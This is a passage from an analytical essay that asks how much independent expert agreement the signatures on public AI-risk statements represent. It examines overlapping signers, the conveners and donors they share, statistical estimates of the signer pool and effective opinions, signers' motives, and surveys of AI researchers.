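Mowshowitz's own record shows how misleading that column can be. He refused to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but signed the extinction statement two months later and the Superintelligence Statement in 2025. He also decided that he had been wrong to be glad the pause letter existed, because opponents had used it ever since to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI. Someone comparing only the pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement would think he had started worrying about the risk between the two, when he had worried about it throughout.

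### A later test with unions and churches

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is a useful test of whether the coalition kept growing. It had the same convener as the Superintelligence Statement and repeats that statement's conditional prohibition almost word for word as one of its 33 principles. The others cover jobs, monopolies, children, privacy and legal liability.

The coalition wrote the text over several workshops and approved it in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). About 90 people attended a secret conference there in January. None of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), an article from The Verge. They therefore can't have followed one another's lead in accepting,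 though they had all accepted an invitation from the same hosts.

More of the individuals who signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had signed earlier statements than its publicity suggested. The launch release names 11 endorsers, and eight of them had signed the Superintelligence Statement: Bannon, Rice, Beck, Moore, Kim, Bengio, Russell and Tristan Harris. At least 13 of the first 25 people on the declaration's own list had signed one of the earlier statements, so at most 48% were newcomers, compared with 68% of the names in the Superintelligence release. The list also includes at least 15 employees of the Future of Life Institute, including the person who wrote the launch release.

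The organisations are a better sign of breadth. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Congress of Christian Leaders were not on the Red Lines list. At least nine organisations endorsed both texts, and nearly all of them work on AI, most on its safety. Unions and churches have members and money, so their support matters more in politics than another professor's. The total of roughly 300 organisations is an overcount, because one entry is "Self" and several organisations appear twice.

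It is harder to say what these organisations agree on. A teachers' union has good reason to endorse the principles on children and jobs whatever it thinks about superintelligence. But it also endorsed the prohibition, and endorsers could object to particular parts, as Project Liberty did when it published reservations about liability and competition. None of the unions or churches published an objection to the prohibition beside its name, which suggests that they at least tolerate the idea, even if they aren't convinced of it.

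Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, was one of the newcomers. In 2023 she had criticised Hinton for treating present harms from AI as less serious than a hypothetical catastrophe. Three years later she endorsed a text that contains the superintelligence prohibition, with Bengio's name at the top of the list. The simpler explanation is that the text included her concerns, though she may have changed her mind about the risk.

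Suleyman's name also appears among the roughly 900 individual endorsers, though not near the top, and the launch release doesn't mention him. If the signature is genuine, the head of Microsoft's superintelligence team has endorsed a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The organisers would have had strong reason to publicise that but apparently didn't, so it is safest to treat the signature as unconfirmed.

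The institute also paid for a poll of 1,004 likely American voters. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed with the conditional prohibition and 9% disagreed. Asked to choose between two general visions of AI, 89% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 73% of Donald Trump's preferred the one with strong human control. The exact margins are not very reliable, because the institute wrote both options and combined fast progress with light regulation in the losing one. Still, no convener selected the respondents, and the poll supports the institute's claim that the demand appeals to both parties.

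### Opponents on the same list

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, organised a statement against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signers within a week.

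Tegmark, Harris and Nate Soares, who want a halt to superintelligence, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies with e/acc, a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. Another signer was Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has argued for years that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated. At least nine of the first 21 people on the list had signed an earlier statement, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, and the law professor Laurence Tribe, who were both on the 2023 list.

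People with opposing views of AI risk could sign this statement because the drafters wrote that Anthropic "warns" that AI could escape human control, and did not say whether the warning is correct. Soares can sign because he believes the warning and thinks the company is ignoring it, while Verdon can sign because he thinks the company uses it to gain power. Counting this statement as one on AI risk would make Verdon and Pinker look like newcomers to a consensus they reject.

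## Whether fame, chance or shared organisers explain the overlap

Two lists drawn from a small field will share some names by chance. Whether 21 or 82 shared signers is a lot depends on how many to expect if the conveners had picked people independently from a stated pool.

### The overlap that chance would produce

Imagine a pool of N people. One convener picks a of them at random, and another picks b without looking at the first list. Each person on the second list then has a probability of a ÷ N of being on the first, so:

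Expected number of shared names = a × b ÷ N

Of the 58 Dialogue signers, 21 are also among the 292 prominent signers of the Red Lines call. If both groups had been drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 people, they would have shared about 1.7 names on average (58 × 292 ÷ 10,000). With a pool of 100,000, they would usually have shared none. AI researchers alone number well over 10,000, so chance cannot explain the overlap if everyone in the field was equally likely to sign.

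The formula can also estimate the size of the pool from the overlap. Dividing 58 × 292 by the 21 shared names gives a pool of about 800 people. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With so few shared names, the estimate is imprecise, and a pool of anywhere from about 530 to 1,300 people could easily have produced the same overlap.

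The lists themselves show that 800 is too low. The extinction statement and the prominent part of the Red Lines list already contain 900 different people between them. The estimate fails because conveners don't pick at random. If person i has a probability pᵢ of being on the first list and qᵢ of being on the second, then:

Expected number of shared names = sum of pᵢ × qᵢ = (a × b ÷ N) + N × cov(p, q)

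The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when people who are likely to be on one list are also likely to be on the other. Fame, conviction, friendship with a convener, or a second invitation to someone who signed before can all cause this. The extra shared names make the pool look smaller than it is.

The error can be large. In an invented example, the real pool has 5,000 people, and every convener knows the same 200 of them. The Dialogues take 40 of their 58 signers from those 200, and the Red Lines organisers take 100 of their 292. The lists would then share about 20 names from the 200 (40 × 100 ÷ 200) and 0.7 from everyone else (18 × 192 ÷ 4,800). The total is again about 21, so the simple formula would again estimate the pool at about 800, about a sixth of the true number.

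Recruitment can also make the estimate too high. The Red Lines organisers sought former presidents and diplomats, whom the Dialogues seldom invite, and this reduced the overlap. So 800 is only a rough lower figure, and the true number could be smaller.

If every convener had drawn signers at random from one pool, the overlap between any two lists would give about the same estimate of the pool's size, but the estimates from the real lists vary widely.

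| Lists compared | Lengths | Shared names | Implied pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues and Red Lines, featured | 58 and 65 | 13 | 290 |
| Dialogues and Red Lines, prominent | 58 and 292 | 21 | About 800 |
| Dialogues and Red Lines, all signers | 58 and about 740 | 22 | About 1,950 |
| Dialogues and extinction statement | 58 and about 690 | 17 | About 2,350 |
| Extinction statement and Red Lines, prominent | about 690 and 292 | 82 | About 2,450 |
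| Extinction statement and Red Lines, all signers | about 690 and about 740 | 93 | About 5,500 |

The pool shrinks as the Red Lines list becomes more selective. One would expect this if every convener thinks of the same few hundred people and several thousand others would sign if asked.

The estimated pool is even smaller for signers based in China. Of the 25 Dialogue signers based there, seven are among the nine prominent Red Lines signers based there, which implies a pool of about 32 people (25 × 9 ÷ 7). The same calculation for everyone else gives about 670 (33 × 283 ÷ 14). The China figure suggests that the conveners reach very few of the country's many thousands of AI researchers, though nine names are too few for a precise estimate.

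### What fame explains

Every convener wants Hinton and Bengio, so their repeated appearances are weak evidence of a network. They also account for little of the overlap. Removing them, along with Yao and Russell, from the Dialogue and prominent Red Lines lists leaves 17 shared names and raises the implied pool only from about 800 to about 900.

Fame is also a poor predictor of who had signed in 2023. Among the featured Red Lines signers, 31% were repeat signers, compared with 27% of the less famous people listed below them. The gap should be much larger if fame were the main reason people sign twice. The comparison is slightly biased against the fame explanation, because many featured signers are famous as politicians or economists, and the Center for AI Safety had less reason to approach them in 2023.

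Obscure repeat signers are more informative. At least five professors in fields far from AI research are on both the extinction statement and the Red Lines call:

- Christopher McKee, who studies physics and astronomy at Berkeley
- Jordan Crandall, who teaches visual arts in San Diego
- Mamuka Matsaberidze, a chemist in Tbilisi
- Emanuel Adler, a political scientist in Toronto
- Eden Lin, a philosopher at Ohio State University

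No convener needed publicity from the academics outside AI who signed both statements, and chance is very unlikely to explain the overlap. If 300 of the 2023 signers and 50 of the prominent Red Lines signers were academics outside AI, drawn from only 100,000 candidates, chance would produce an average of 0.15 shared names. These figures are guesses, chosen to favour the chance explanation.

Retired academics show the same pattern. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists 14 emeritus professors among its 227 other initial signers, and seven of them had signed the extinction statement. That is a higher rate than among the Nobel laureates and former ministers on the main page. But the sample is tiny, and retired professors may be more likely to answer emails asking them to sign.

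These people may have signed again because someone contacted the 2023 signers, or because they are committed supporters who look out for such appeals and sign them unprompted. The timing favours renewed contact. Of the 93 people on both lists, 82 are among the featured and initial signers and only 11 are among the 450 or so others. "Initial" seems to mean early, not eminent, because Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is among the others. The text was not public before the launch, so an early signer must have heard about it from an organiser or another signer.

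This is an inference from where names appear on a web page. The initial group is somewhat larger than the number of signers announced at launch, so some of its members must have joined later. A committed supporter could have been among the first of these. If the organisers did write to all 690 or so of the 2023 signers, about one in seven signed.

### How the Red Lines organisers found their signers

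The acknowledgements of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe in unusual detail how the organisers recruited signers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, wrote the first drafts in February 2025. Two people identified the most important signers to approach, and others handled outreach to officials, civil society groups and AI companies. The Future Society joined as a partner only in July, after an acquaintance suggested the idea to Segerie. The campaign therefore created some of the ties between the conveners.

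The organisers don't mention anyone contacting the 2023 signers again, but one adviser could have offered a way to reach them. Adam Khoja, whom the organisers describe as the "statement lead" at the Center for AI Safety, advised on strategy and commented on early versions of the text. The organisers don't mention a mailing list, so any link to the 2023 signers through Khoja remains a guess. Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum was also an adviser.

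The organisers also thank five signers by name for bringing in others: Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report; Edward Yee of FAR.AI; Fabien Roger of Anthropic; and Tom Schaul and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Researchers who survey hard-to-reach groups call this snowball sampling. Each participant suggests acquaintances, who then suggest their own, so the sample includes many people who know one another even though nobody planned it.

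The company signers fit this description. Google DeepMind had two of the named recruiters, Anthropic had one, and OpenAI had none. Google DeepMind also supplied twice as many signers as Anthropic and three times as many as OpenAI. But it may simply have had more people to ask, so the match is weak evidence by itself.

Italy is a better test, because one volunteer, Delfina Belli, was responsible for recruiting the country's key signers. At least 15 of the 292 prominent signers held posts at Italian institutions, including the physicist Giorgio Parisi and the former prime minister Enrico Letta. None of the 15 is a known signer of the extinction statement, whereas about four would be if they had repeated at the same rate as the other prominent signers. A recruiter with different contacts produced a different kind of list, which supports the view that repeat signing depends heavily on who asks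 people to sign.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also chose its wording to attract signers. In a discussion after the launch, they said they had hesitated over the word "extinction" and kept it from the centre of the text because they believed it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could get. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which early trials with signers suggested was more concrete for policymakers.

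That choice helps explain why two-thirds of the prominent signers were new. The newcomers' share therefore reflects the organisers' drafting skill as well as the spread of an opinion.

### The people the conveners share

Most of the organisations behind the statements have at least one direct tie to another.

| Organisation | Role | Ties to other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Convened the extinction statement | Its director signed in Shanghai and signed the Red Lines call, which the centre also endorsed |
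| Future of Life Institute | Convened the Superintelligence Statement | Four leaders or co-founders signed both the extinction statement and the Red Lines call; the institute commented on the call's draft |
| Safe AI Forum | Runs the Dialogues | Its director advised the Red Lines organisers |
| FAR.AI | Organised the first Dialogue | Its chief executive signed the Red Lines call, which FAR.AI also endorsed |
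| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Partner at Ditchley, co-organiser of the Red Lines call | Its founder and executive director both signed in 2023 |
| The Future Society | Co-organiser of the Red Lines call | Its founder and three other staff signed in 2023 |
| French Center for AI Safety | Started the Red Lines call | No known role in the earlier statements |
| Concordia AI | Took part in the Shanghai Dialogue | Its chief executive signed there, in 2023 and on the Red Lines call |
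| Tsinghua institutes | Employ Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu | Six of the nine prominent China-based signers of the Red Lines call have Tsinghua posts |

The Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI have the closest tie. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that FAR.AI gave the Forum a legal home and advice from 2023 while the Forum built its own staff. The Forum became a separate non-profit in 2025, with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI on its board in a personal capacity. It would be a mistake to treat the two as independent endorsers of any statement from before 2025, and it would be hard to justify for later statements.

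Niki Iliadis is the clearest case of a signer who became an organiser. She signed the extinction statement as a director at The Future Society and was a lead organiser of the Red Lines call two years later. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, did much the same.

These ties explain less of the overlap than readers might expect from the table. Of the 82 people on both the extinction statement and the prominent Red Lines list, 13 work for or founded one of the nine organisations, counting Tsinghua as one. The other 69 have no such tie, though many may know someone who does. Removing the 13 raises the implied pool only from about 2,450 to about 2,700.

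In China, a few institutions matter much more. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Tsinghua as the centre of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI institutions. CnAISDA's listed phone number and address are both at the university. At Tsinghua, Yao leads the College of AI, Xue leads the institute for international AI governance, and Fu leads the centre for security and strategy. Even Liang Zheng, the one newcomer among the prominent China-based signers, is vice dean of Xue's institute.

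Singer and colleagues also suggest that Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China by signing the extinction statement and attending the British government's 2023 summit, and that the same people later built CnAISDA. If that is right, some ties between signers formed because they had signed.

### Work the signers do together

Signers also meet through research. After the 2023 summit, the British government asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng Yi sat on its expert advisory panel, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Through these people and Mindermann, its scientific lead, the report connects the Dialogues, Concordia AI and the Red Lines call. In 2024, Bengio, Yao,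 Xue and many co-authors also published an article in *Science* warning about extreme risks from AI.

The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities for AI safety, came out of a conference in Singapore. Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Xue and Zhang were among its leading authors, and all six had signed a statement at a Dialogue. Smaller events also bring together the same institutions. During Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, Concordia AI ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes, Trager's group at Oxford and the Oxford China Policy Lab.

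Joint work of this kind is normal in science and probably improves the statements, since people who have argued over the evidence for months are less likely to sign something careless. A problem arises when a campaign cites one shared project in support of another. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that an international consensus is growing. Its evidence includes the Dialogues' call for red lines and the Singapore Consensus, and it presents the Red Lines call as the response. Most of the Singapore Consensus's leading authors and many of the Dialogue signers also signed the Red Lines call, so the agreement among the three texts comes partly from the same people.

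The Global Call for AI Red Lines does something similar when it cites the Beijing Dialogue under the heading "Scientific Consensus". Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 13 also signed the call. The organisers also report that the same six kinds of risk, such as loss of control and harm to children, "surfaced independently" at their workshops in five countries. "Independently" is too strong, because the workshops were part of a campaign whose website already listed examples of most of these risks, though the participants may well have raised them without prompting.

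### Who pays for the network

The conveners share donors as well as people. Jaan Tallinn, a repeat signer and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, funds a large annual grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants, including $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $772,000 for its lobbying arm, $919,000 for FAR.AI and $336,000 for The Future Society. The published table, which covers most but not all of the round, does not list the Safe AI Forum, the French Center for AI Safety or the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

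Twelve evaluators help Tallinn choose the recipients. They estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and he decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Nine evaluators agreed to be named, and at least six of those had signed one or more of the statements. These signers include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The round's recommendations included $1.6 million for the institute, but nearly all of it came from a panel on which neither of them sat.

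Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is a larger donor. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, an entry in a database of the field, records two grants from the foundation to the Forum, totalling $1,167,513. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a foundation grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years, made in September 2025, mostly to expand its research and set up a governance team. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, and five of its staff signed the extinction statement.

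Longterm Wiki also notes that critics worry about the concentration of funding around this foundation. A similar criticism of the statements is that funding created the network of signers. A few wealthy donors who fear advanced AI fund organisations, which hire people who share that fear, and those people draft statements and invite one another to sign. On this view, the public sees hundreds of signatures that reflect the opinions of a few donors.

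Some of the evidence is consistent with shared funding explaining part of the overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, Tristan Harris and Jeffrey Ladish signed all three mass statements, and each leads or co-founded an organisation that Tallinn's 2025 round supported, with recommended grants of $2 million, $468,000 and $1.1 million respectively. Such grants can pay the salaries of full-time campaigners, who can follow every new appeal and sign it on the first day.

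This explanation fits the scientists less well. Of the 13 people who signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and a statement at a Dialogue, only Hendrycks and Trager lead organisations in the same table. Most of the others are university professors who were eminent before any of these organisations existed. The conveners also receive a small share of the donors' money. The four grants listed above total about $2.3 million, or 8% of the roughly $29 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates the round allocated to AI. The fund offered part of its money only if other donors matched it, a condition it says is meant to make recipients less dependent on a single source.

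Defenders of the network can also point out that specialists in any small field know each other. People who study volcanoes attend the same conferences, review one another's papers and apply to the same funders, and nobody distrusts their warnings about eruptions because of it. Shared funding may also result from shared belief. Tallinn and Moskovitz presumably fund work on AI risk because they think the risk is real, and would look for people who already agree.

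The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is the best example of belief coming first. Its board chair, Jason Burnett, and one of its trustees, David Orr, had both signed the extinction statement by October 2024. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026. The grants can't have led to the signatures because they came later, but this order doesn't prove that the signatures led to the grants.

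The Chinese signers' concerns also predate the Dialogues. Singer and colleagues report that in 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles that included controllability, and that Xue Lan chaired the body behind a 2021 document calling for AI to remain under human control. Both had therefore taken public positions on controlling AI years before they signed statements at meetings that foreign donors may have paid for.

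The reply is convincing about what the leading signers believe, but much less so about which of their beliefs end up in a public statement. Even a donor who changes no one's mind decides which groups can afford to hire staff, fly professors to Venice and spend seven months collecting names. The Berkeley astronomer Christopher McKee had nothing obvious to gain from any of these grants, but he may have signed twice because a grant paid for someone to write to him.

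## How much independent agreement the signatures represent

Even if McKee fully agreed with both statements he signed, his two signatures are weaker evidence than those of two astronomers who had never met, because any mistake behind his first signature was probably behind his second as well. The same applies, more weakly, to different people who read the same papers or trust the same colleague. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so a hundred such signatures are weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments.

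### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n people each estimate a risk, and each estimate is off by some error. Let v be the variance of those errors, which measures how widely they scatter, and let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. If everyone were independent, r would be 0 and the average of the n estimates would have an error variance of v ÷ n. With correlation, the variance is larger:

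Variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the 65 featured signers of the Red Lines call, the effective number is about 28 if r is 0.02 and about 9 if r is 0.1. The table shows the effective numbers for longer lists at the same two values of r.

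| List | Signers | Effective number at r = 0.02 | Effective number at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines, featured | 65 | 28.5 | 8.8 |
| Red Lines, prominent | 292 | 42.8 | 9.7 |
| Red Lines, all signers | About 740 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Superintelligence Statement | 134,015 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

The effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many people sign. At r = 0.1, increasing the signatures from 65 to 134,015 adds only about one independent opinion.

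Where the new signers come from matters much more. Suppose 13 people join the 65, again with r = 0.1. If they belong to the same circle as the 65, the effective number rises from 8.8 to 9.0. If their errors correlate with each other but not with those of the first 65, it rises to about 12. By this reasoning, the 15 Italian signers of the Red Lines call, whom a volunteer with different contacts helped to recruit, may add more independent agreement than another 15 people from AI safety organisations would.

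These values of r are assumptions, because nobody has measured the correlation among the signers. A researcher can't estimate it from the lists, since everyone on them gave the same answer. Measuring it would require asking signers many questions whose answers later became known, then checking whether colleagues tended to get the same ones wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The formula applies to averages of numbers, but a signature is more like a vote. The classic result on votes is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question of fact, the votes are independent, and each voter has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of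 being right, the majority in a group of 65 will be right about 95% of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 65 will be right about 5% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage. Nobody can check AI experts' record at predicting human extinction, so how likely they are to be right about it is unknown.

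Later versions of the theorem allow for correlated votes. In a simple case, 65 voters all rely on the same research, which has a 90% chance of supporting the correct answer. Each voter has a 60% chance of voting for the answer the research supports. The majority will then be right about 86% of the time. Adding voters raises this towards 90% but never past it, because a larger majority is more likely to match the research even when the research is wrong. The correlation between any two of these votes is only about 0.015, so even a tiny correlation can limit a crowd's accuracy.

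Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't fit petitions well. Petitions record only the yes votes, so nobody can tell whether the signers were a majority of the people asked. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether AI could cause extinction is such a question, but whether preventing it "should be a global priority" depends partly on what people value.

### Whether repeated signatures add nothing

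Someone who favours the network reading could argue as follows:

1. Contact between signers makes their opinions correlated.
2. Correlated opinions are weaker evidence than independent ones.
3. Repeated signatures from people in contact therefore add nothing.

Signers have contact with each other through shared conveners, donors and research projects. But people who already agree also seek each other out, and contact doesn't always produce agreement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known one another's work for decades, yet LeCun rejects the warnings that the other two signed.

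In a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the opinions of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The survey can't show whether the arguments persuade people who read them or whether worried people are more likely to read them.

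Correlation does weaken evidence, but the formula concerns correlated *errors*, and people may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. If ten radiologists examine one X-ray and all see a fracture, their opinions are highly correlated. Their agreement makes it unlikely that any of them misread the X-ray, but it doesn't rule out that the hospital mixed up two patients' X-rays. Similarly, the signers' agreement is only as good as the research they all rely on. A sceptic would therefore make a stronger case by criticising that research than by pointing out that the signers know one another.

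Repeated signatures can still add evidence, even if contact causes correlation and correlation weakens evidence. If the errors in one person's judgments in 2023 and 2025 have a correlation of 0.9, the two signatures together are worth about 1.05 independent opinions. The second signature adds almost nothing if little has changed in between, but important new results can make it more informative.

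Suppose a scientist has a 90% chance of signing again if the new results are alarming and a 45% chance if they are reassuring. Her signature then doubles the odds that the results were alarming. If she were equally likely to sign either way, her signature would not change those odds.

A repeat signer also adds information by endorsing a stronger claim. For example, the 21 people who signed again in Shanghai endorsed a warning about existing systems as well as future ones. An individual can do the same without a petition. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano of Anthropic now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This added a current view of how soon the risk might arise, which an old signature could not have contained.

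### Why people sign

So far, the argument has assumed that people who sign a statement believe it. Studies of signers suggest that this is only roughly true.

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students emailed 143 early signers of the March 2023 pause letter, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. One thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. The sample was small, and the students deliberately contacted nearly every early signer with an MIT connection, so these proportions may not hold for the letter's other signers.

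Moshe Vardi, one of the people they interviewed, "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter but signed it anyway. He also signed the extinction statement and the Red Lines call. He may agree much more with those, but a count of repeat signers would treat his three signatures as equal.

A larger study found similar motives in another field. In 2019, 854 scientists signed a commentary in *Nature* calling for an end to the use of "statistical significance", a conventional threshold for deciding whether a result is more than chance. *Petitions in scientific argumentation* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2019) surveyed the signers, and 248 (29%) replied. Of those, 83% had signed to draw attention to the argument and 31% to make it more convincing. Only 15% agreed with every word, though another 78% agreed with most of it. About 17% had read only a summary of the draft before signing.

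Hardwicke and Ioannidis also examined signers' own research. In a random sample of 100 signers, 62 had published a paper with quantitative data in 2018. In their most recent such paper, 43 of the 62 had used the phrase they would soon ask other scientists to give up. Some may have changed their minds before signing, but a signature was a poor guide to what a scientist had been doing a few months earlier.

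The clearest example from the AI statements is the security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement. Two days after its launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean that the risk was serious but no cause for panic. He said he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

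Schneier could misread the sentence because it combines a claim about extinction with a comparison, and a reader can agree with one but not the other. The text was short so that more people could speak up, but a short text also leaves more room for different readings. One case can't show how common such misreadings were, and most people who misread a statement probably never publish a correction, especially if they like how the press reported it.

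Some people may also sign because of pressure. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, Ioannidis (2020) warned that when senior academics encourage their staff to sign a petition, junior researchers may comply to avoid appearing defiant. Six signatures from a laboratory head and five assistants could then represent little more than one person's judgment. Ioannidis added that petitions rarely include the conflict-of-interest disclosures a journal would require. There is no direct evidence that anyone felt pressure to sign the AI statements, and pressure is unlikely to explain why the laureates and retired professors signed.

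If one person signs out of fear of extinction and another out of concern about jobs, they probably don't share the same errors, so their signatures are more independent. But when motives vary like this, each signature is weaker evidence that the signer believes in extinction risk. The pause letter's signers seem to have agreed most strongly that AI development was moving too fast.

### What other researchers believe

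People can also agree with a statement without signing it. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Philosopher* (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard never signs petitions because she thinks people should persuade by argument, not by how many others agree. A survey can include people like her, and it also records disagreement.

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes replies from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words. The next table compares these two surveys with Field's.

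| Survey | People counted | Response rate | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Fieldwork June–July 2024, published 2026 | 4,260 | 4–8%, depending on definition | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3%, malicious use 11% (3,718 answers) |
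| Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agree |

The 2023 figures are three years old, and we can't assume the researchers' opinions have stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, their forecast of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

Critics also objected to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking for a probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

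AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, gives a partly convincing reply in its *FAQ*. The invitation to about 20,000 researchers described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an excess of worried specialists can't explain it. But someone who has hardly considered the question may answer "5%" just because it sounds small.

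All three surveys had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that matches the share of invited people who started their survey. About 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% are in the final analysis. People with strong opinions in either direction may have been more willing to reply.

The 5% median and the 3% share are compatible, because a researcher may think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Another 4% of those who named their greatest worry chose alignment and control, which is close to what many signers fear. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but signing the extinction statement did not require that belief. Still, the survey is good evidence that the signers' main concern was not the main concern of most AI researchers in 2024.

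Field's results also show that agreement depends heavily on wording. While 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone with both views might either sign the extinction statement or dismiss it.

### How many non-signers agree

None of these surveys asked researchers whether they would have signed the 2023 extinction statement, so any estimate has to infer agreement from their answers to similar questions. According to Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Few respondents can have signed the statement, since it has only about 690 known signers and many of them are not AI researchers. A fair estimate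 is therefore that two-fifths to a half of the non-signers who replied had views similar to the signers' views.

The figure for all AI researchers could be lower. Applied to all 2,778 respondents, 38% is about 1,050 people. They would make up only about 5% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted in the extreme case that everyone who did not reply put the chance below 10%. But even 1,050 people is more than all the known signers of the extinction statement. The concern therefore extended beyond the signers' network in 2023, though it is much less certain that a majority of AI researchers shared it.

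*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Field had earlier asked a related question, when to build AGI, and found little consensus, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. The newer result suggests that support for strong measures extends well beyond the signers, but slowing and stopping are very different demands, and how much the result shows depends on who replied.

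Other recent samples are less useful here because of how their participants were selected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts, 99% of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They are well qualified to compare risks but can't represent researchers who have never worked on the subject. Only 8% of those who gave a region were from Asia, whereas 43% of the signers at the first four Dialogues were based in China.

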